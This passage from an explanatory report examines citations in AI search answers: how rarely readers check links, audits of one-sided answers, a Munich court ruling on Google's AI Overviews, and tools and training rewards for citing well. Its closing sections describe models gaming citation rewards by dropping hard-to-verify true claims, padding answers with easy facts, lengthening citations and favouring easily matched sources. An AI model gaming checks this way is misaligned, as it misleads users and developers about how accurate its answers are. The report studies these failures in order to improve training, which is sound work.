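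The votes matter because developers can train models on such preferences. Naboulsi's simple preference model favoured answers with more citations, and Search Arena suggests that human voters do the same, whether or not the citations support the claims. Training a model to win these votes would therefore reward it for citing more but do little to reward accurate citation.

### Who checks the links

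Ding and colleagues recorded participants hovering over citations in 193 of 1,976 cited answers, or 9.8%. Hovering showed only the source's address, so participants probably read the sources for an even smaller share of answers. People who saw five citations were more likely to check than people who saw one.

Participants gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. Ding and colleagues interpret this as people checking answers they already doubted, but checking might itself have lowered their trust. Separating the two explanations would require an experiment that asks people to check randomly chosen answers.

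Li and Aral found that with references, people spent about six seconds longer on each answer and made 0.33 more clicks, counting clicks anywhere on the page and not just on links. Six extra seconds could mean that people spent an extra minute on one answer in ten, or that everyone glanced at the links and moved on. The extra time came mostly in the first three answers and then faded. People whose first answer contained a bad link trusted that answer and later ones about as much as everyone else did.

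Participants in both experiments were paid to evaluate answers, which probably made them more attentive than usual. In ordinary use, Google users click on links less often when the results include an AI summary, according to a 2025 Pew Research Center study cited in Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026).

A link can correct a reader's false belief only if the reader opens it and notices that the source doesn't support the claim. Other readers leave believing the claim, perhaps more firmly because of the link. If 10% of readers check a claim and half of those notice the problem, 95% of readers remain uncorrected. The other 5% correct only their own beliefs, and the false claim stays in the answer unless they report it and the developer acts on the report.

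There is a good reply to this. Most people never check a restaurant's kitchen, but they benefit from the inspector who does. Links let a few experts audit a system that millions use, and a developer who expects an audit has a reason to prevent errors in advance. If r is the chance that a reader both finds an error and reports it, and n readers see the same error, then

P(at least one report) = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

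If each reader who sees an error has a one in a thousand chance of reporting it, an error that 3,000 people see has a 95% chance of being reported, while one that 20 people see has a 2% chance. Reader reporting therefore works well for popular questions and badly for obscure ones, such as those about an unknown company. It also works less well for chatbots than for encyclopedias, because a chatbot writes a new answer each time and different readers may see different errors.

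A report must also have consequences. A developer has a financial reason to prevent an error only if

cost of preventing it < P(somebody detects it) × loss if they do

Links make answers easier to audit, so errors are more likely to be caught. How much a provider then loses depends on whether customers, journalists or courts react. So far, audits alone have not produced steady improvement. Researchers had been publishing audits of AI search since 2023, yet Oumi found that Google's links supported its correct answers less well in early 2026 than a few months earlier.

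An audit of links would also miss supported claims whose sources are wrong.

### One-sided and overconfident answers

Readers also take cues from an answer's wording. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) put 303 questions to nine configurations of AI search products in August 2025 and audited the wording and citations of the answers. There were 168 debate questions, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", and 135 research questions from specialists in fields such as medicine and meteorology.

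The audit has eight measures. Three cover the text: the share of answers that are one-sided, the share that are overconfident, and the share of statements that are relevant to the question. Three cover the sources: the share of listed sources that the answer never cites, the share needed to support its statements, and the share of relevant statements that no listed source supports. The last two cover the citations. Accuracy is the same as citation precision except in how it treats partial support, and thoroughness is the share of all possible correct citations that the answer includes.

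An answer to a debate question is one-sided if it lacks statements for one of the two sides. A one-sided answer is overconfident if a language model rates the confidence of its wording 5 out of 5. On 100 answers, the model's confidence scores correlated at 0.72 with those of human annotators.

Neither measure depends on whether the answer is right. If the evidence is one-sided, a firm, one-sided answer is accurate but still counts as overconfident, while a tentative answer that is wrong does not. The example question also assumes that alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels, so an answer that only explains why will be one-sided. The measure therefore partly captures how readily a system accepts the user's framing.

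The researchers compared search modes, which answer quickly, with research modes, which search repeatedly and write reports:

| System | One-sided | Overconfident | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, search | 69.7% | 16.4% | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| GPT-5, research | 54.7% | 15.2% | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| YouChat, research | 63.1% | 19.6% | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Perplexity, research | 63.1% | 5.6% | 97.5% | 58.0% |
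| Copilot, Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Gemini, research | 80.1% | 11.2% | 53.6% | 50.3% |

Perplexity's research mode worded its answers more cautiously than its ordinary search did, but its sources supported less of what it wrote. The ordinary search was the most assertive system. More than 83% of its answers to debate questions were one-sided and more than 90% were very confident, so at least 73% were both. In research mode, only 5.6% were both. However, research mode had the highest share of unsupported statements. The reported shares for the ordinary search modes of Perplexity and You.com were between 23% and 47%.

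By contrast, GPT-5's share of unsupported statements fell from 58.9% in search mode to 12.5% in research mode, but its share of overconfident answers barely changed. Copilot's research mode gave one-sided answers almost every time, but none were overconfident because it hedged. In this audit, confident wording was a poor guide to how well the sources supported an answer.

Some of these figures look unreliable, so the large contrasts are more believable than the exact percentages. Three of the eight scores for GPT-5's research mode are exactly 87.5%, although they measure different things, and a fourth is 12.5%, exactly what is left over from 100%. For Perplexity's research mode, 58% of citations were accurate, but the listed sources supported only 2.5% of the relevant statements. That is odd unless most of the accurate citations were attached to irrelevant statements. The language model that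 judged support also agreed only moderately with human annotators (a correlation of 0.62).

Long source lists can mislead readers who judge an answer by how many sources it lists, because the answer may not cite them all. YouChat's research mode listed an average of 57 sources per answer but cited only about a third of them in the text. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues argue that such lists give a false impression of validation.

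### A model's own calibration

A model is well calibrated if the claims it gives a 90% probability are true about 90% of the time. DeepTRACE doesn't measure calibration, because it scores the wording of answers without checking whether they are true. It also has no uncited answers for comparison. The trust experiments don't measure calibration either, because they study readers, not models.

A direct test would ask a model the same questions with and without a citation requirement, and have it state a probability for each answer. The quantity to compare is

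overconfidence = average stated probability − share of answers that are correct

Citing could make a model's confidence more or less accurate. A model that searches for evidence and finds none might lower its estimate, which would help. But a model that looks for agreement may become overconfident. In the earlier Bayes example, a model that didn't account for how hard it had searched for a supporting page would put the chance that the claim is true at 98% when it was 86%.

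In another part of Li and Aral's experiment, showing readers a model's uncertainty reduced their trust. Some participants saw colours that marked whether Google's search had found support for each statement. The colours lowered trust by 0.16 points, more than references raised it, and did so even when they marked well-supported statements as well as doubtful ones. A company that wants users to trust its answers therefore has a reason to add links and leave out warnings, although the warnings may tell readers more.

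### Google's liability in Munich

"Defensible" also has a legal meaning, and a German court has considered whether linked sources protect the company that publishes an AI answer. On 28 May 2026, the Regional Court Munich I held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews about a publishing house and its subsidiary. The court granted an interim injunction ordering Google to stop repeating the statements (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). Google faces fines of up to €250,000 per violation.

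The statements appeared for searches that included words such as "scam", according to TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*. The overview described the publishers as "known for dubious business practices" and accused the subsidiary of luring customers into subscription traps and often changing its name. The court found that the AI had mixed up the publishers with companies that really were disreputable.

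According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the court reasoned that the overviews have their own wording and contained claims that appeared in no source. It also reasoned that treating them like search results would leave the victims of such claims without a legal remedy, since they could not pursue a website for an accusation it never made.

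The linked sources therefore did not protect Google. Techdirt reports that none of them connected the publishers with the disreputable companies, and that the court called the false claims "the defendant's own statements".

Google argued that users could check the results for themselves, but the court rejected the idea that this was their responsibility, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). The argument would also have been weak in practice, because few people check. The court treated the text as Google's own despite the label "Übersicht mit KI" ("AI overview") above it.

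Liability is harder to judge when the linked page makes the false claim itself, as with the accounts of the fictional oil terminals. The Munich publishers' case did not involve this situation. According to the editors' headnotes in LG München I (2026), the operator is liable for overviews that contain untrue factual claims infringing a company's rights. That wording requires the claim to be untrue but doesn't mention whether a source supports it. But one of the court's three grounds was that the linked pages did not contain the claims, so a faithful summary of a false page might lead to a different result.

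The ruling is not final. Google said in June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026), and a later news search found no report of a decision. Other German courts are considering the issue. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) notes that the Regional Court of Berlin II ruled on a provider's responsibility for AI answers days after the Munich court.

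If the ruling stands, it will strengthen the argument that a few people who check answers can push developers to make them more accurate. The publishers, who had a motive that ordinary readers lack, noticed the false claims, sent Google a demand to stop, and sued when it did not respond appropriately. But this pressure applies only to claims that harm somebody able to sue, which excludes errors such as a wrong date for a battle. Developers could also reduce their risk by having their systems decline questions about named companies, which would lower answer coverage without making the remaining answers more accurate.

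## Checking citations and training models to cite well

If a prompt only asks for citations, nothing happens when the model cites badly. To enforce the request, a developer has to check each citation and, if it fails, make the model try again, delete the claim, or lower the answer's score in training. Software can check whether a source exists and estimate whether it supports the claim.

### Checking that a source exists

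Models with web search still invent web addresses. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined ten systems from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Between 3% and 13% of the addresses these systems cited did not open a page and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages.

The researchers built urlhealth, a tool that a model can call while it writes. It requests each address and reports whether the page loads. If the server replies that the page does not exist, the tool looks for an archived copy. If it finds one, the page once existed. If it doesn't, the model probably invented the address. For other outcomes, such as a blocked request, the tool reports "unknown". The model can then replace or drop the link and check again.

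Three models answered 435 questions written by experts:

| Model | Broken links without the tool | Broken links with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The true remaining rates are probably a little higher, because the tool could not classify 10% to 20% of the links. When the researchers opened 600 unclassified links in a real browser, 11% were dead. If that share applies to GPT-5.1, about another 2% of its links were broken. The tool can also mistake a real page for an invented one if the page disappeared before the archive saved it.

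The model must also act on the tool's results. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing addresses that the tool had flagged, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were not live. Replacing a dead link with a live one also leaves the claim unchanged, and the experiment did not test whether the new pages supported the claims.

A developer can go further with scholarly references and stop the model from writing them at all. Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, connected Claude Sonnet 4.5 to DBLP, a database of computer science publications. The model searches the database, chooses a record and passes on its key. Software then fetches the entry and writes it to a file, so the model cannot alter a name or a page number.

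Szeider tested this on 104 vague requests, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025", and repeated the experiment three times:

| Result | Web search only | Database, model writes entry | Database, software writes entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Missing details or authors | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0% |
| Wrong details | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
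| Nothing found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

The middle column shows how much accuracy a model loses just by copying out a record it has found. But the database barely reduced the share of wrong papers. These errors are harder to notice than invented references because the paper exists and its details are correct. Szeider attributes them to ambiguous requests, which a user could clarify in ordinary use. The test also favoured the database, since all 104 papers came from DBLP.

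A less strict design lets the model write the reference and then revise it against a database record. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, tested this with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 931 papers. With web search alone, 50.9% of references were correct in every field. A separate revision step raised this to 78.3% and rarely introduced new errors. Combining the search and the database lookup in a single step produced smaller gains and more new errors. The comparison may overstate the benefit of the lookup tool, because the same tool helped build the answer key. Revision fixed most references that had only one or two wrong fields, but only two of the 14 in which the model had clearly described a different paper.

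Databases contain errors too. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) describes a Semantic Scholar entry with a truncated title and a Google Scholar listing for a paper that does not exist.

### When the checker is wrong

In January 2026, İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced to any work. İlter re-examined the data after a reader asked how that figure fit with the paper's other numbers. The corrected version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (November 2026), reports 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%.

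The original program read the citations from PDF files. Many of the citations ended with a DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication. When the PDF conversion dropped the space after a DOI, the program included the next words in the identifier, and the lookup found nothing. The program also mistook fragments of tables for references. İlter checked the 939 flagged citations against the papers' source files and found that 652 resolved to the cited work and none were fabricated.

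The program also missed the actual fabrications. Nine of the 13 were in the 16 papers from which it had extracted no citations. Most of the fabricated references combine parts of real ones. For example, one has the correct identifier of a paper called Self-Refine but lists invented authors and adds "with GPT-4" to the title, so a checker that only looks up the identifier would approve it. An automatic comparison of authors flagged only two of the nine references of this type.

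İlter made the final judgements with help from Claude and without a second human reviewer, so the count of 13 is not certain. The rate also describes published papers, whose authors may have removed invented references, so it doesn't show how often models produce them.

This difference in rates determines how useful a checker is. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that searches the web and scholarly databases. On references from real manuscripts, it caught 95.1% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 5.2% of the genuine references. Among 10,000 references of which 0.14% are fabricated, it would catch about 13 of the 14 fakes and wrongly flag about 515 genuine references. If 20% were fabricated, as in some tests of models without search, 82% of its flags would be correct. These figures are rough, because *CiteAudit* also counts a real paper cited with the wrong author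 or venue as fake.

Artificial test data can understate how often a citation checker wrongly flags genuine references. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 genuine references in Shi and colleagues' artificial test set, but 48% of the genuine ones from real manuscripts.

### Deleting unsupported claims

Checking whether sources support a model's claims can remove false claims as well as bad references. In the invented ledger, sources support 66 of the model's 85 claims. If a perfect checker deletes the other 19, the share of claims that are true rises from 82.4% to 90.9% (60 of 66). But this also leaves out 20 of the 80 true claims that the model made without the citation requirement, because the model dropped ten when it had to cite and the checker deleted another ten. Six false claims remain because their sources support them.

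Real checkers make mistakes. Take the earlier example's strict judge, which rejects 20% of supported claims and accepts 5% of unsupported ones, and its lenient one, which has the two rates swapped. If these mistakes are unrelated to whether a claim is true, the ledger gives these averages:

| Checker | True claims kept | False claims kept | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 15 | 82.4% |
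| Perfect | 60 | 6 | 90.9% |
| Strict | 48.5 | 5.3 | 90.2% |
| Lenient | 59 | 7.5 | 88.7% |

Compared with the lenient checker, the strict one deletes about ten more true claims in order to remove two more false ones.

The choice of checker matters this much in practice too. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) applied two automated checkers to the same 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, an AI search feature on the discussion site Reddit. MiniCheck found 28.8% of the claims unsupported, while a general language model found 11.0%. A filter based on MiniCheck would delete about 576 claims, and one based on the language model about 220. The two checkers agreed that a claim was unsupported in only 8.7% of cases.

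A filter could do less damage if it treated claims that the source contradicts differently from claims that the source doesn't mention, since the unmentioned claims may still be true. In *LLMpedia* (2026), the checker may label a claim "refuted" only if the evidence contains an incompatible statement, such as a founding date of 1920 instead of 1850. Deleting a refuted claim removes an error if the source is reliable.

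### Repairing the claim or the citation

A system can rewrite a claim to match its source instead of deleting it. For example, adding that the court struck down the Missouri camping law would make that answer both supported and accurate. But rewriting can also make a true claim false, as when the system replaces a correct date from the model's training with a wrong one from the page it finds.

*Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) tested whether two models that could use tools would correct their unsupported claims. One, a Qwen model, made unsupported claims in 33 of 512 cases. It corrected all 33 when it received evidence against them, but kept all 33 when the check returned no information. In a separate test of automatic checking, 21 of 64 cases contained an unsupported claim. Checking reduced errors by a net ten and turned no correct answer into a wrong one. Of the results from 2026, this is the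 closest to a before-and-after count of errors, and it favours checking. With only 64 cases, though, the true rate of harmful changes could be as high as 4.6%.

Sometimes the claim is correct and only the citation needs fixing. Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure*, give the example of a question asking when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document identifies the capital as Kinshasa, and another reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. A model that gives this date but cites only the second document has answered correctly with incomplete evidence, and a strict filter would delete its answer.

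Buchmann and Gurevych measured this problem using questions with known answers and known evidence, and scored citations only where the answer was correct. All but the smallest models cited almost perfectly on simple questions that needed one document. On questions that needed two to four documents, GPT-5.2 cited an average of 87.0% of the necessary documents in its correct answers, and Qwen3-32B, an open model, cited 76.1%. Models usually cited the document that contained the final answer but often left out the documents for earlier steps.

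The researchers then combined the model's own citations with two other signals: how much attention the model gave each document, and how well a search program matched the document to the question and answer. This improved the citation scores of six open models by at least 5% in relative terms, averaged over all the tests. The method doesn't change the answers, so it can keep a filter from removing true claims but can't correct false ones.

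### Training with citation rewards

Checking every answer takes time, so developers also try to train models to cite well in the first place. An early example is Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*. They gave Llama 2, a small open model, separate rewards for three things:

reward = 0.2 × [(expected facts included − expected facts missing) + (supported sentences − unsupported sentences) + (useful citations − useless citations)]

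They also trained versions with only the first reward or only the other two. They tested each version on ASQA, on QAMPARI, which asks for lists, and on ELI5, a set of explanatory questions from Reddit. Each cell gives the share of expected facts in the answers, then citation recall:

| Rewards | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 40.2%, 77.7% | 17.5%, 20.6% | 11.9%, 61.3% |
| Expected facts only | 41.3%, 49.5% | 23.1%, 16.0% | 13.6%, 41.1% |
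| Citations only | 39.8%, 79.4% | 12.6%, 20.3% | 11.2%, 62.9% |

Rewarding only citations made the answers less complete on all three sets, and most of all on the list questions, where leaving out an item is easy.

A further test measured support and truth separately. On expert questions that the model had not trained on, the full method raised the share of supported sentences from 51.3% to 66.1%, but the share of claims that an automated fact-checker judged true barely changed, from 83.5% to 83.8%. The trained model also wrote 14% fewer sentences, so it probably made fewer false claims in total, but mainly by saying less. The starting model already cited sources, so the test can't show how citing compares with not citing, and the model is old. Even so, few tests measure so directly whether better citations come with more accurate claims.

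Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use a reward that depends on the cited text's influence on the model. Let r be a statement in the answer, C the whole document and E the cited sentences. A good citation should make the statement less likely when the researchers remove E, and keep it likely when they remove everything else:

reward = [log P(r | C) − log P(r | C without E)] + [log P(r | E) − log P(r | C)]
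= log P(r | E) − log P(r | C without E)

Suppose the model gives a statement a probability of 0.20 with the whole document, 0.02 without the cited sentences, and 0.16 with only those sentences. The reward is log(0.16 ÷ 0.02), or about 2.1. A citation that made no difference would get a reward of about zero.

For each statement, the researchers generated ten candidate citations and kept the one with the highest reward. This raised a combined score for citation precision and recall from 73.8 to 77.5. Training the model to prefer these citations gave a similar score, 77.9, without generating candidates each time. Selecting citations can't affect correctness, because it leaves the statements unchanged. Training could have affected it, but the correctness score only rose from 69.6 to 69.8.

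Because the reward measures influence, it discourages post-rationalization more directly than a check of support does. But it can undervalue good citations, since removing a cited sentence has little effect if the document repeats the fact elsewhere or the model could state the fact without it. And if the document is wrong, citing the sentence that led the model to repeat the error earns a high reward.

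Researchers have continued to develop citation rewards in 2026. *MCite-RL*, which works with visual sources, rewards both correct answers and citations that overlap the right part of the page. *ATTRICITE* trains a small model to find the paper that a published author cited for a passage. The model gets full reward for repeating an author's poor choice but none for finding a different paper that supports the passage equally well. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, which trains research agents, 60% of the citation reward depends on a combined measure of citation quality and 40% on format. A statement should be "almost identical" to its source to get the judge's top rating for support, and this favours copying.

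### How a model can pass without being right

Huang and colleagues' reward for support adds 0.2 for a sentence that passes the check and subtracts 0.2 for one that fails. If q is the chance that a sentence passes, then

expected reward = 0.2q − 0.2(1 − q) = 0.4q − 0.2

The average reward for including a sentence is positive whenever q, its chance of passing the citation check, is above 50%, whether or not the sentence is true. For example, including a true claim that appears on few pages and has a 30% chance of passing lowers the reward by 0.08 on average, while including a false claim that appears on many pages and has a 90% chance raises it by 0.16. A model trained only on this reward would learn to leave out the true claim and include the false one.

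It could also learn to pad its answers with safe facts. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce five methods of training models to be more accurate. One of them, FactGRPO, includes this term in its reward:

supported claims ÷ (1 + all claims)

An answer with one claim supported by evidence scores 0.5, and an answer with nine such claims scores 0.9, so the model can raise its score by adding easy facts. In the reproduction, 36% of the model's biographies contained supported claims that were irrelevant to the question. FactGRPO also rewards relevance, but that evidently did not prevent the irrelevant claims.

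The researchers could not reproduce in full the published results of any of the five methods. When they trained the same base model with each method, only two cases, both involving long answers, showed a significant improvement on common tests. The methods reward accuracy rather than citation, but several of their rewards depend on checking claims against evidence, as citation rewards do.

SelfCite's model at first learned another shortcut, citing more text without choosing it better, because the citations with the highest rewards tended to be slightly longer. The average citation grew from 83.5 to 152.9 tokens, and on one set of questions precision fell from 77.9% to 62.9%. Chuang and colleagues fixed this by adding random nearby sentences to the rejected citations, so that length no longer distinguished good examples from bad ones. Precision then rose to 82.3%.

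A model could also learn to choose sources that are easy to match to a claim rather than sources that are reliable. A promotional website states its claims plainly, whereas a careful report may qualify them or spread the evidence over several pages. If developers only check whether the source supports the claim, the website gets a perfect score. They could also score the source's reliability or search for pages that contradict the claim, but these checks would also contain errors that a model could learn to exploit.

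The most direct remedy is to reward true answers alongside good citations. Both rewards are necessary, since Khan and Bhuyan found that search agents trained mainly on correct answers cited no more faithfully than before. But rewarding truth requires questions with known answers. Developers have plenty of trivia questions like this, but far fewer of the open questions that people ask research agents. For those, they often have to check answers against sources instead.
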